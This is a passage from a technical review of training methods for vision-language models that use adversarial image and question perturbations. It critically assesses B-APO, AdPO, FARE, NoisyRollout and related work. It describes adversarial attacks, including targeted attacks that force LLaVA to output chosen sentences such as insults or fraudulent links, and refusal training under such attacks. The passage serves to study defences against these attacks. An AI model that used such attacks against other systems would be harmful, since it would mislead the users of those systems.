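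Liu, Xiong and colleagues use nearly the same comparison in MBPO to select chosen answers. They pick answers with a high "image information gain", which is an answer's log-probability with the image minus its log-probability with a blank image. B-APO in effect requires rejected answers to have a gain below −0.5.

This threshold applies to the log-probability of the whole answer, so it is stricter for a one-word answer than for a long one. The rejected answers from the image-side attack average 38.6 tokens. An answer of that length passes if each token is, on average, about 1.3% more probable without the image, and small differences in phrasing could produce that increase.

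The filter also doesn't check whether the answer is wrong. For example, the reference model might tend to describe a brown bear in a dim photograph as black. "Brown" is then more probable without the image than with it, so the filter treats a correct answer as biased.

The filter kept 7,523 of 10,000 answers from the image-side attack and 7,391 of 10,000 from the question-side attack. Training without the filter lowered the commonsense bias score on VLind-Bench, where higher means less bias, from 60.7 to 57.2. A stricter threshold of 1.0 kept 51.8% of the answers and gave a score of 58.9. Oddly, a threshold of zero, which removes just the 5% of answers that are no more probable without the image, did slightly worse than no filter, at 56.8. Differences this small in the tests of B-APO's parts therefore deserve little weight.

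### Training on the original input

The model trains on three kinds of pair at once, with equal weights:

L = L_DPO(y_c, y_r) + L_DPO(y_c, y_lang) + L_DPO(y_c, y_vis) + β KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The chosen answer y_c is the same throughout. The rejected answers come from the original dataset (y_r), the image-side attack (y_lang) and the question-side attack (y_vis). The last term keeps the model close to the reference model.

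Every DPO term compares answers to the original question about the original image. Unlike a stability pair, B-APO doesn't train the model to give the right answer for a perturbed image, so it doesn't directly train resistance to perturbations. Zhao, Ding and colleagues nevertheless present the method as a min-max game and as distributionally robust optimisation, which means minimising the loss for the worst inputs near the training data. Neither description fits the loss above, because the attack lowers a divergence instead of raising the training loss, and the training step doesn't use the perturbed input. Their theoretical bound on the loss for shifted inputs depends on the loss at perturbed inputs, which B-APO doesn't minimise.

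Training starts with a warm-up on the original pairs. The perturbation budget then rises over four epochs, from 0.01 to about 0.023, then about 0.037, then 0.05. The first two epochs use one gradient step, and the last two use three steps of a third of the budget each. The three steps move a value by the full budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. For the same budget, the multi-step attack is therefore never larger than a single step, but its direction is more accurate.

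Zhao, Ding and colleagues say the schedule is needed to prevent early collapse, but their test shows no collapse without it. The schedule scored 60.7 on commonsense bias, compared with 60.2 for three steps throughout and 59.8 for one step throughout. Keeping the budget at 0.01 gave 59.3, and raising it to 0.10 gave 58.7.

To save computation, B-APO reuses a stored gradient when a new image's features are similar enough to those of an earlier image. It doesn't compare the questions, so the stored gradient may come from a question with quite different text-only answers. Reusing gradients reportedly lowers performance very little. If many of the reused gradients did come from other questions, the exact target matters less than the argument for B-APO implies.

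### Results on the bias and hallucination tests

The main experiment trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 14,914 pairs from the two attacks plus 10,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a preference dataset built with AI feedback. The closest competing method is NaPO, by Zhang, Tang and colleagues, which combines a noise-robust loss with rejected answers from masked images or questions.

| Training | Commonsense bias (higher is better) | Language prior (higher is better) | Object HalBench (% of responses with invented objects) | AMBER (% of responses with hallucinations) | MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) |
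|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.6 | 36.4 | 2.11 |
| DPO | 39.4 | 25.4 | 32.0 | 23.4 | 3.23 |
| mDPO | 0.3 | 0.4 | 35.3 | 22.4 | 3.28 |
| NaPO | 58.9 | 44.0 | 25.7 | 20.7 | 3.31 |
| B-APO | 60.7 | 45.8 | 24.8 | 19.9 | 3.36 |

B-APO is ahead on every test, but its lead over NaPO is small. Its 1.8-point lead on each of the first two tests exceeds the variation between three training runs, where the standard deviation was at most 0.5. But the averages reported for three runs of NaPO are identical to the figures in NaPO's own paper, which would be surprising if these were new runs. Zhang, Tang and colleagues also tried several masking schemes. One reached 62.3 on commonsense bias and another 47.8 on language prior, both higher than B-APO. On InternVL-Chat-V1.5, a model with a different design, B-APO led NaPO by 1.6 points on commonsense bias and 1.4 on language prior. Training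 B-APO took about nine hours on eight GPUs, compared with six hours for NaPO.

The first two columns come from VLind-Bench, and only one of them requires the image. In the other, the commonsense bias test, the prompt also states the fact that contradicts common sense, so a language model can pass without the image. Lee and colleagues gave this test to Vicuna-13B, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-13B, and it got 69.2% right. LLaVA-1.5-13B got 31.5%, and B-APO training raised that to 43.6%. A higher score means the model more readily accepts a statement that contradicts common sense, which is useful but is not visual grounding.

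The language prior test does depend on the picture. But the scores that Zhao, Ding and colleagues give for the untrained models match Lee and colleagues' plain accuracies, which include items on which the model failed the easier tests. Such scores can be misleading. Lee and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with RLAIF-V scored 35.7% on language prior but passed only 8.3% of the tests of recognising an object in the picture.

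The original LLaVA-1.5-7B's zeros in the first row most likely come from a fixed response pattern, such as answering "true" to everything. Each VLind-Bench item contains one true and one false statement, and the model must classify both correctly, so a model that always answers "true" fails every item. LLaVA also scored zero on recognising objects, although its POPE results show that it usually detects whether an object is present. Part of the rise to 45.8 may therefore come from a change in this response pattern. The mDPO row supports this interpretation, since mDPO scores near zero on VLind-Bench but has hallucination results close to those of DPO.

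LLaVA-1.5-13B is a better test case because it passed 92.1% of the recognition items before any preference training. Its language prior score rose from 20.9 to 25.1 with NaPO and to 26.4 with B-APO. The 5.5-point gain with B-APO is far less than the smaller model's result would suggest.

### The score without either attack

The version of B-APO "without both attacks" scored 57.9 on commonsense bias, while ordinary DPO on the original 10,000 pairs scored 39.4. This gap suggests that the perturbations are not the only reason B-APO works.

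Zhao, Ding and colleagues don't define this version, but two of their experiments together give a clue. They removed an attack in one and set the weight of the corresponding pairs to zero in the other. Each cell lists the commonsense bias score, then the language prior score.

| What they removed | The attack | The pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Image side | 58.3 / 40.7 | 56.9 / 38.7 |
| Question side | 59.1 / 42.1 | 55.1 / 42.8 |
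| Both | 57.9 / 40.0 | 39.4 / 25.4 |

The version without attacks probably still trained on extra rejected answers from another source. If removing an attack also removed its preference pairs, the two columns would agree, but they differ, most of all in the last row.

The model may have sampled these answers from the unperturbed input, and the filter then selected the ones that looked most biased. Or the answers may have come from masked inputs, which would make this version close to NaPO and explain why its commonsense bias score is within a point of NaPO's 58.9. The loss could also be responsible. B-APO can use a noise-robust loss for its automatically generated pairs, and such a loss made a large difference in NaPO's experiments, where plain DPO on pairs from masked inputs scored only 43.4 on commonsense bias and 32.2 on language prior.

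The two attacks account for a minor part of B-APO's improvement over DPO. B-APO gained 21.3 points over DPO on commonsense bias, and 18.5 of them remained without either attack. On language prior, the test that needs the picture, 14.6 of the 20.4 points remained, so the attacks seem to contribute about 6 points there.

Zhao, Ding and colleagues conclude that the image-side attack matters most for language prior and the question-side attack for commonsense bias. But in the same table, removing the image-side attack lowered the commonsense bias score by 2.4 points, while removing the question-side attack lowered it by only 1.6, so the image-side attack mattered more on both tests. The results of removing whole sets of pairs do fit their conclusion, with losses of 3.8 points for the image side and 5.6 for the question side. Rejected answers that ignore the question may well help with commonsense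 bias, but the results don't show that the question-side attack makes them helpful.

### Targeted and random perturbations

To test whether the direction of the perturbation matters, Zhao, Ding and colleagues replaced their attacks with untargeted noise of the same size.

| Source of the extra rejected answers | Commonsense bias | Language prior |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted attacks | 60.7 | 45.8 |
| Random directions | 55.4 | 41.2 |
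| Gaussian noise | 56.2 | 40.8 |
| No attack | 57.9 | 40.0 |

Training with targeted perturbations scores about 5 points higher than training with random noise of equal size. On language prior, noise did slightly better than no attack, but on commonsense bias it did slightly worse, so exposure to disturbed inputs alone doesn't help. This is consistent with small random changes mostly cancelling out and leaving the answer unchanged. Such answers would often be correct, so the filter would probably discard more of them. Some of the gap could then come from having fewer training pairs rather than worse ones.

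MBPO provides independent evidence from stronger models and perturbed pixels. Liu, Xiong and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs whose rejected answers came either from attacked images or from images with random noise. With Qwen2-VL-7B, the share of Object HalBench responses with invented objects fell from 10.9% to 10.2% with random noise and to 7.8% with the attack. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it fell from 14.1% to 12.4% and 7.5%. The attack brought little gain on general tests. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's MM-Vet score fell from 62.2 to 61.5 with noise and to 61.3 with the attack.

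One of their examples suggests why the attacked images were more useful. When asked which historical landmarks a picture showed, Qwen2-VL-7B named the Colosseum and the Pantheon if the image was attacked, but said only that there was a castle if random noise was added. The first answer fits the question and is specific enough to be useful as a rejected response. However, the random noise had a standard deviation of 1 and was not matched to the size of the attack, so the difference could come from the strength of the perturbation or its direction. B-APO's comparison separates these two factors better.

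*TARS* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) perturbs the question's tokens and leaves the image unchanged. It uses CLIP to find the tokens least related to the picture, then masks them or replaces them with random ones. DPO then compares the usual two answers under the altered question, so TARS trains on the perturbed input, unlike B-APO. An additional loss keeps the overall pattern of the model's internal vectors stable. With 4,800 pairs, the masking version lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER to 13.2%, compared with 26.4% for DPO, and raised coverage from 56.6% to 59.6%. The fixed CLIP rule doesn't search for the change that raises the loss most, although Zhang, Tao and colleagues call the perturbation a worst case. Their evidence for choosing tokens this way is also inconsistent. Altering random tokens gave a hallucination rate of 28.7%, which is worse than DPO although they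 describe it as a modest improvement, while a separate test without the CLIP rule gave 17.7%. Random changes to the question either do harm or provide most of the benefit, depending on which figure is right.

### Reading the picture or distrusting common sense

B-APO's image-side attack and filter select rejected answers because the model would give them high probability without the image. This creates a shortcut specific to B-APO, since the model can lower the loss by making predictable answers less probable whatever the image shows.

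A model could use this shortcut to get full marks on both of the VLind-Bench tests that Zhao, Ding and colleagues report. In these tests, the statement that contradicts common sense is always the true one, so the model could accept every strange claim and reject every familiar one without looking at the pictures. VLind-Bench has a knowledge test to detect such models, but plain accuracy doesn't take its results into account.

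Results on ordinary photographs are some evidence that B-APO does more than teach the model a general distrust of likely answers. On AMBER, the trained model mentioned 54.8% of the objects present, compared with 52.0% after DPO, and hallucinated in fewer responses. General distrust should have made it mention fewer real objects, since most objects in ordinary photographs are expected. Liu, Xiong and colleagues checked MBPO more directly by tracking the image information gain during training. It rose for the chosen answers and stayed low for the rejected ones, so the chosen answers came to depend more on the image.

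Some of B-APO's errors look like a bias against common-sense answers. Zhao, Ding and colleagues examined 200 errors by hand and attributed about 12% to overcorrection, where the model rejects an expected answer that is correct. In their example, a dog is partly hidden behind a fence. The DPO model answers "A dog", while the B-APO model describes an animal, possibly a dog, behind a vertical structure. A filter that treats expected answers as biased without checking whether they are true would encourage this error.

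The second type of error is failing to keep track of the steps in a multi-step question. Asked how many cups two people would hold after one hands a cup to the other, the model found the cups but miscounted. The third type is miscounting small or overlapping objects, which Zhao, Ding and colleagues attribute to poor localisation. They support this with a breakdown of VLind-Bench results in which object counting improved least, by 1.7 points. But VLind-Bench sorts its items into 11 concepts, such as climate, diet and landmarks, and counting isn't one of them, so it is unclear which items this figure covers.

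A further test used 500 VLind-Bench examples, each altered in one of three ways: Gaussian noise, heavy JPEG compression, or a question reworded in medical or legal language. B-APO scored 54.3 on commonsense bias and 41.2 on language prior, against 51.2 and 38.5 for NaPO. Compared with their scores on the full benchmark, B-APO lost 6.4 and 4.6 points and NaPO lost 7.7 and 5.5. B-APO's lead therefore grew, but only by the equivalent of four to seven examples out of 500. In about a third of the examples, only the question was altered and not the picture. None of the alterations was optimised against the model.

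## Preference pairs that train resistance to perturbed images

Unlike B-APO, a method meant to make a model resist perturbations has to train it on perturbed inputs. Researchers first did this with image classifiers, calling it adversarial training, and later with the encoders in vision-language models. The encoders became much harder to attack, but the models described ordinary photographs less well. AdPO uses preference pairs to try to prevent this decline.

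### Adversarial training of an image encoder

Adversarial training puts one optimisation inside another. For each training image, PGD looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The training step then adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the perturbed image:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The search for perturbations starts again at every step, because a perturbation that fooled the old parameters may not fool the new ones.

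CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA, comes with a text encoder that maps sentences into the same vector space as images. CLIP can therefore classify an image without further training. It compares the image's vector with those of sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and picks the sentence whose vector is closest in direction. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), ordinary adversarial training destroys this ability by breaking the match between images and text.

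Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, put the text into the loss. Their method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), uses ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. If φ(x) is the image's vector and ψ(k) the vector of the sentence for class k, the loss for an image of class y is

L = −log( exp f_y / Σ_k exp f_k ), with f_k = cos( φ(x + δ), ψ(k) )

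The attack raises this loss and the training lowers it, so the encoder learns to keep a perturbed image of a dog close to the text "a photo of a dog". Accuracy under attack rose by more than 31 points, averaged over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two problems with using such an encoder in a vision-language model. The loss involves only the ImageNet class names, so training can distort the features of everything else. When they trained a TeCoA encoder with a budget of 2/255, its accuracy rose from 74.9% to 80.2% on ImageNet but fell from 77.9% to 50.1% on a test of car models. The loss also depends only on the direction of a feature vector, not its length. Training can therefore change the length without affecting the loss, but LLaVA's connector uses the features without normalizing them and was trained on their original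 scale.

Their own method, FARE, needs neither class names nor a text encoder. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_org, and trains the new encoder to reproduce the original features even when the image is under attack:

L = max ‖ φ(x + δ) − φ_org(x) ‖² over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

If this loss reached zero, the new encoder would give the original features for both clean and perturbed images. LLaVA could then use it without retraining. Two passes over ImageNet are enough to train the encoder, and they take about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

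In practice the loss stays well above zero, but FARE distorts the features much less than TeCoA. On clean ImageNet photographs, the average squared distance from CLIP's original features was 32.7 for FARE and 236.9 for TeCoA. Under an attack at 4/255, the distance from those features was 903.8 for plain CLIP and 103.9 for FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues compute the loss on a single summary vector per image, although LLaVA reads the vectors of all the patches. In their early experiments, including the patch vectors did not improve the results.

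### The cost on ordinary photographs

Replacing LLaVA's CLIP encoder with a more robust one makes its captions of unattacked images worse. Schlarmann and colleagues measured this with CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption matches several human captions and can exceed 100. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 115.5 with the original CLIP encoder. It scored 109.9 with FARE and 98.4 with TeCoA when those two encoders were trained at 2/255. Training FARE at 4/255 gave more protection against strong attacks but lowered the clean score to 102.4.

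The robust encoders also made LLaVA worse at recognizing which objects are in an image. Its average F1 score on POPE fell from 84.5 to 80.8 with FARE and 75.9 with TeCoA, and to 76.3 with FARE trained at 4/255. So a model can become harder to mislead with perturbations while hallucinating more on ordinary images. This is probably because adversarial training discourages the encoder from using the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, so it loses real information about the image.

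*Double Visual Defense* (2025) attributes the problem to too little tuning instead, and trains CLIP on attacked images from the start of pretraining. This takes far more compute than two passes over ImageNet. Later methods that need less compute mostly combine the two older ideas. AdvFLYP, from *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), uses image-text pairs from the web, the kind of data CLIP first learned from, instead of class names. According to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), AdvFLYP also matches the original model's features and predictions.

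### AdPO's pairs

FARE compares features, but a small distance between features can hide a difference that affects the language model's output, such as whether an object is a fork or a knife. AdPO, by Liu, Gui and colleagues, therefore runs a whole vision-language model during training and compares the text it generates.

Each training step begins by running FARE's attack on the encoder for ten steps of PGD. The version of AdPO published at ICLR 2026 uses a perturbation budget of 2/255. The first version, from April 2025, also trained encoders at 4/255.

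The model then describes both images in response to a prompt such as "What is the content of the image?" The description of the clean image becomes the chosen answer y_c, and the description of the perturbed image becomes the rejected answer y_r. The method generates these answers with the current model instead of taking them from a fixed dataset, so it needs no labels and the rejected answers reflect the model's latest mistakes.

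With V for the clean image and V′ for the perturbed one, the preference loss is

L_pref = −log σ( β [ s(y_c, V) − s(y_r, V′) ] )

This is a cross-image pair, so the usual Z term is left over. The loss doesn't include the right answer on the perturbed image, so for the photograph of the plate and fork, a model that switched from "knife" to "spoon" under attack would lower the loss, just as one that recovered "fork" would.

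There is a less obvious problem when the attack fails and the model gives the same answer, "fork", for both images. Liu and colleagues argue that the pair then expresses no preference and causes no update. That would be true if the loss compared both answers on one image. Here the images still differ, so the loss becomes

−log σ( β [ s(fork, V) − s(fork, V′) ] )

This image pair trains the encoder to make a correct answer less likely on a perturbed image that people can't distinguish from the original. This will happen more often as the encoder becomes more robust, so the preference loss on its own may undo some of the robustness it creates.

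### The term for the right answer under attack

Liu and colleagues add a second loss because, as they acknowledge, the first doesn't explicitly encourage correct answers on perturbed images. In the April 2025 version it is the ordinary loss for training a language model, applied to the clean image's answer with the perturbed image as input:

L_lik = −Σ_t log π( y_c,t | V′, earlier tokens )

Here y_c,t is the t-th token of the chosen answer. The total loss is L_pref + λ L_lik, with λ set to 1.

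The conference version multiplies each token's term by the probability the model currently gives that token, treating the probability as a constant. If "fork" has a probability of 0.30 on the perturbed image, its term keeps 30% of its original weight, and the term for a token with a probability of 0.01 keeps 1%. Liu and colleagues adopted this weighting because plain fine-tuning tends to overfit. As a side effect, the model learns least from the tokens the attack has suppressed most.

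Even so, the likelihood term usually has a stronger effect than the preference term. With β = 0.1, the preference loss acts on an answer's log-probability with a weight that starts at 0.05 and never exceeds 0.1. The likelihood term's weight for "fork" in the example is 0.30, six times the starting weight of the preference loss. This should be enough to outweigh the preference loss when it would lower the probability of a correct answer.

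Running a 7-billion-parameter language model at every training step would take a lot of compute, so AdPO uses a smaller one. Liu and colleagues attach CLIP's image encoder to OpenELM, a language model with 450 million parameters, and update only the encoder. Training takes two passes over ImageNet, as it does for FARE. They then put the trained encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B without changing the rest of the model.

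Freezing the language model makes a text-only rule harder to learn, because every change in the answer has to come through the image features. The encoder could still shift all its features in a direction that makes some words less likely, but that is a much more awkward way to encode such a rule. Freezing also leaves the language model's own tendencies unchanged, so when an image's features are ambiguous, LLaVA will guess the same way as before.

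### Results on LLaVA-1.5

The table shows CIDEr scores on COCO and accuracy on VQAv2. All the robust encoders trained at 2/255.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
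| AdPO, April 2025 | 114.3 | 62.7 | 40.7 | 71.9 | 34.1 | 23.1 |
| AdPO, ICLR 2026 | 115.3 | 68.9 | 47.6 | 73.6 | 52.3 | 37.6 |

In the conference version, AdPO loses almost no performance on clean images and beats FARE by a wide margin under attack. But a perturbation of 2/255 still lowers its caption score by 40%, and when Liu and colleagues raised the budget to 16/255, the score fell to 20.2, compared with 8.2 for FARE.

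The results in the first version were more mixed. AdPO was clearly ahead on captions, but its advantage over FARE nearly vanished on VQAv2, and at 2/255 it was slightly behind. The attacks used 500 randomly chosen images per dataset, which leaves a standard error of about two points on VQAv2. Sampling noise of that size could explain a difference of 0.8 points but not the 17-point lead in the conference version.

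Besides chance, a difference in attack strength could also explain the gap between the two rows. Liu and colleagues report exactly the same scores for plain CLIP, TeCoA and FARE as *Robust CLIP* does, so they probably took them from there. In that case, the comparison is fair only if they attacked their own encoder equally hard.

Schlarmann and colleagues attack images in several stages. They first run 100 iterations of APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, against each of several correct answers. They then attack the surviving images again at higher numerical precision, and for questions they also try to force the answers "Maybe" and "Word". Liu and colleagues cite this work and describe the first stage, including the rule for dropping images that the attack has already broken, but they don't mention the later stages.

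The details of an attack can greatly affect the scores. Schlarmann and colleagues compared their procedure with an earlier, single attack on 200 samples per dataset, using a different vision-language model, OpenFlamingo, with a FARE encoder. At 2/255, the model scored 67.9 on COCO under the earlier attack and 30.4 under the new one. On VQAv2, it scored 38.0 and 26.3, respectively. A weaker attack could therefore account for much of AdPO's lead, though the conference paper does not establish that Liu and colleagues used one. Running FARE and AdPO through the same code would show whether the lead depends on the attack.

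The scores on clean images are the more reliable part of the result because they don't depend on the attack. On POPE, LLaVA scored 83.7 with AdPO, compared with 80.8 for FARE and 84.5 for plain CLIP. AdPO avoids most of the hallucination that FARE adds, but it doesn't make LLaVA better at identifying what is in an ordinary photograph than it was with plain CLIP.

Liu and colleagues also trained encoders for models that don't use CLIP, with similar results. For Qwen2.5-VL, clean accuracy on VQAv2 went from 84.3 to 84.1 with AdPO and to 73.8 with FARE. The small model used for training is an exception, as AdPO lowered its clean VQAv2 accuracy from 69.5 to 65.2. This is a bigger loss than in LLaVA, which wasn't used to train the encoder. One would expect the reverse, and Liu and colleagues don't comment on it.

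### Whether the gain comes from preferences

AdPO's designers intend the preference loss to protect performance on clean images and the likelihood loss to provide robustness. The obvious test is to vary λ, the weight of the likelihood loss.

Liu and colleagues contradict themselves about the effect of λ in the first version. They write in the method description that a larger λ improves robustness and a smaller one improves clean performance, but they write the opposite when they report the experiment. In the conference version, they repeat the test on Flickr30k, another captioning dataset, and report instead that the clean score hardly changes with λ, while robustness rises until λ is about 1.

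The conference version includes an ablation. Its scores for the full method match those on VQAv2 at 2/255, so the other rows presumably refer to the same test.

| Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Direct adversarial training | 66.3 | 42.2 |
| AdPO with the plain likelihood term | 70.0 | 41.1 |
| AdPO, updating the whole small model | 72.3 | 50.4 |
| AdPO | 73.6 | 52.3 |

Liu and colleagues don't define "direct adversarial training", but it most naturally means training the model to give the right answer on perturbed images, without preference pairs. If so, training without preference pairs raises accuracy under attack from plain CLIP's 2.9 to 42.2, about 80% of AdPO's total gain. Adding preference pairs to a plain likelihood term then raises the clean score by 3.7 points but barely changes robustness. The remaining 11 points of robustness appear only when each token's term is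 weighted by the model's confidence, a change unrelated to preferences.

The two scores in the second row are identical to those the first version reported for an encoder trained at 4/255, but the full method trained at 2/255. If Liu and colleagues reused the old result, the row differs from the full method in two ways. The first version's encoder trained at 2/255 would be a better comparison. It scored 71.9 on clean images and 34.1 under attack. Those figures strengthen the impression that the preference pairs protect performance on clean images, and 18 points of robustness would have to come from the confidence weighting. That is surprisingly large for a change that reduces the weight of the hardest tokens, and it is another reason to rerun the attacks.

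The experiment on λ, however, suggests that the preference loss produces considerable robustness on its own, even though it never rewards the right answer on a perturbed image. Scores under attack stay between roughly 32 and 40 as λ varies from about zero, where the likelihood term is almost switched off, to 1.5. On the same dataset at 2/255, plain CLIP scores 1.6 and FARE scores 29.5. The preference loss could have this effect because the rejected answers keep changing. Each time the attack produces a new wrong answer, the loss makes that answer less likely too, and the easiest way for an encoder to avoid all of them may be to keep the perturbation from changing the features.

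These results suggest that either loss can provide most of the robustness, and that the preference pairs matter mainly for clean performance. Preferences may not be needed even for that. The chosen answer in each pair is the model's own description of the clean image, so the preference loss also trains the model to keep its normal behaviour. Training on the same description for both images, with no rejected answer, might protect clean performance just as well, but neither version of AdPO includes this control. They also don't try a stability pair, which would compare "fork" with "knife" on the perturbed image and so train the model to prefer the right answer under attack.

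The exact form of the preference loss seems to matter little. In the first version, Liu and colleagues replaced DPO with four related losses and measured accuracy on VQAv2 with encoders trained at 4/255. Under attack at the same strength, DPO scored 32.4, three of the alternatives scored between 32.0 and 32.6, and SimPO, which has no reference model, scored 30.7. One would expect such similar scores if most of the robustness came from the likelihood term, but they would also fit a preference loss that contributes whatever its exact form.

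### Forcing a particular sentence

The attacks so far only had to make LLaVA's answer worse. Targeted attacks try to make the model produce a specific output, such as an insult or a link to a fraudulent website, and they need many iterations. Schlarmann and colleagues found that, at a budget of 2/255, a targeted attack on LLaVA with plain CLIP succeeded in 59% of cases after 500 iterations and in every case after 10,000.

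Liu and colleagues ran 10,000-iteration attacks at 4/255, using five target sentences with 20 images each. All 100 attacks succeeded against plain CLIP, three succeeded against FARE and none succeeded against AdPO. The difference between three and zero successes in 100 attempts could be due to chance, and zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. When Schlarmann and colleagues earlier tested FARE trained at 4/255, none of their 150 attacks succeeded.

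The test is also easier than it sounds, because targets such as "An earthquake is about to happen" have little to do with most photographs. Liu and colleagues report that attacks succeed much more often when the target is close to what the image shows. In one failure, the attack makes LLaVA with the AdPO encoder call a white frisbee in a woman's hand a plate. In another, the model describes people walking down a busy street as playing there.

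These near misses matter most for grounding. A user would notice an earthquake warning under a picture of a sandwich but would have no reason to doubt the plate. Near misses also resemble the mistakes that a language prior produces. AdPO is therefore least robust to the kind of wrong answer that the other methods use as training data.

### The same idea applied to refusals

In *Adversary-Aware DPO*, Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025) apply the min-max idea to safety training. Their attack looks for the perturbation that makes a harmful answer most likely. DPO then teaches the model to prefer a refusal on the perturbed image, in effect using a stability pair. They also train the reference model against attacks beforehand. The data consist of 200 harmful requests with images, plus 500 ordinary examples to keep the model useful. The goal differs from grounding because a refusal can be the right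 response to a harmful request whatever the image shows.

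## Reinforcement learning on perturbed images

AdPO generates new answers as the model changes, but still compares them two at a time. Reinforcement learning can compare a group of answers at each step and use a program to score them. Several methods now alter images during this training. Many of their training questions come from mathematics, because a program needs a definite answer to check.

### Group relative policy optimization

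These methods build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), originally a way to improve mathematical reasoning in text-only models. For each question, the model writes G answers, and a program gives each one a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage measures how it did relative to its group:

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r) ) / std(r)

Suppose the model answers "What is on the table?" four times for the photograph of a plate and a fork, and only one answer is right. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

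Training then maximises the average over the group of

min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − c, 1 + c) A_i )

where ρ_i is the answer's probability now divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clipping, with c typically around 0.2, removes the incentive to change that probability much further in a single update.

GRPO has no explicit preference pairs, but it makes the same kind of comparison. Let g_i be the gradient of the log-probability of answer i. At the start of an update, if every answer counts equally, the advantages combine the gradients as follows:

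Σ A_i g_i = Σ ( g_right − g_wrong ) / ( G · std(r) )

The sum on the right-hand side covers every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. GRPO therefore uses the equivalent of three response pairs in the example, and of 36 in a group of twelve with six correct answers. As in AdPO, the answers are always recent, but here the program determines which ones are better.

### Mixing answers from clean and noisy images

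*NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni et al., 2025) forms each group from two versions of an image. The model writes six answers for the original and six for a copy with Gaussian noise, and GRPO computes the advantages over all twelve. The update treats every answer as a response to the original image. As in SeVa, the noisy copy is used only to generate answers, but NoisyRollout doesn't have to assume that those answers are worse, because a right answer gets the same advantage whichever version it came from.

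The drawback is that the model might never have written some of these answers for the original image. The ratio ρ ignores this mismatch, which can make training unstable. NoisyRollout therefore fades the noise out over T training steps, starting from strength α₀:

α_t = α₀ · ( 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(t − m)/T)) )

With λ = 30 and the midpoint m at step 40 of 60, the noise is still almost at full strength at step 20, falls to half at step 40 and has nearly vanished by the end.

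Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,100 problems from Geometry3K, a set of geometry questions with diagrams. On new Geometry3K problems, accuracy was 51.4% with GRPO and 54.9% with NoisyRollout. The average over four other mathematics benchmarks and HallusionBench rose from 53.3% before training to 57.2% with GRPO and 59.2% with NoisyRollout. When the comparison was repeated with the training data in different orders, NoisyRollout led GRPO by 1.2 to 2.0 points. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the lead was only about 0.8 points.

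Greater variety among the answers doesn't fully explain the gain. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the model choose less probable tokens more often, raised GRPO's average over all six tests from 56.2% to at most 56.7%, compared with 58.5% for NoisyRollout. GRPO also scored below NoisyRollout when the model generated up to 20 answers per question from the clean image.

Without the fade-out, accuracy on Geometry3K fell to 43.9%, well below GRPO, and noise that was too strong at the start made training diverge. Cropping and rotation also failed, because they often removed information the problem needed and left groups with no right answers. GRPO can learn little from such groups, although a crop that hides the evidence is useful in an image pair.

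Liu and colleagues suggest that the contrast between clean and noisy answers refines the model's perception, but their results show that it isn't essential. The average over six tests was 56.3% with no noisy answers, 58.5% with the usual half, and 57.8% when all twelve answers in a group came from the noisy image. About two thirds of the gain therefore remained without any clean answers for comparison.

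Two variants of the method failed. Training each answer on the image that produced it, which would include training directly on noisy images, brought no meaningful improvement over GRPO. Deducting 0.1 from the reward of every answer generated from a noisy image made training diverge, because the model learned to tell these answers from the clean-image ones instead of getting better at reading the images.

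NoisyRollout's gain on HallusionBench is also small when compared with the untrained model answering directly. NoisyRollout scored 72.1% and GRPO 69.8%, while the untrained model scored 71.2% when it answered directly and 64.6% when prompted to reason first. Training with NoisyRollout mostly recovered the accuracy that the model had lost by reasoning first.

### Noise in pixels or in hidden states

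Jerge, Pelczar and Downes (2026), in *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels*, tested whether the noise has to be in the image at all. Their method, noise-contrastive GRPO, keeps NoisyRollout's mixed groups and fading schedule but adds the noise to the language model's last hidden layer while it processes the prompt:

h̃ = h + σ · ( ‖h‖ / √d ) · z

Here h is a hidden vector with d numbers, z is random Gaussian noise, and σ sets the size of the change relative to h. Because the noise enters after the last layer, it directly affects only the choice of the answer's first token, and the rest of the answer can change only if that token does.

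They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Geometry3K with each kind of noise and marked all answers with the same fixed rules. The average in the last column excludes WeMath, one of the mathematics tests.

| Training | Geometry3K | Average of five other tests | Average without WeMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.9 | 52.0 | 52.8 |
| Hidden-state noise, σ = 0.2 at the start | 53.9 | 53.0 | 53.7 |
| Hidden-state noise, σ = 0.5 at the start | 53.7 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
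| Pixel noise | 52.1 | 56.2 | 54.1 |

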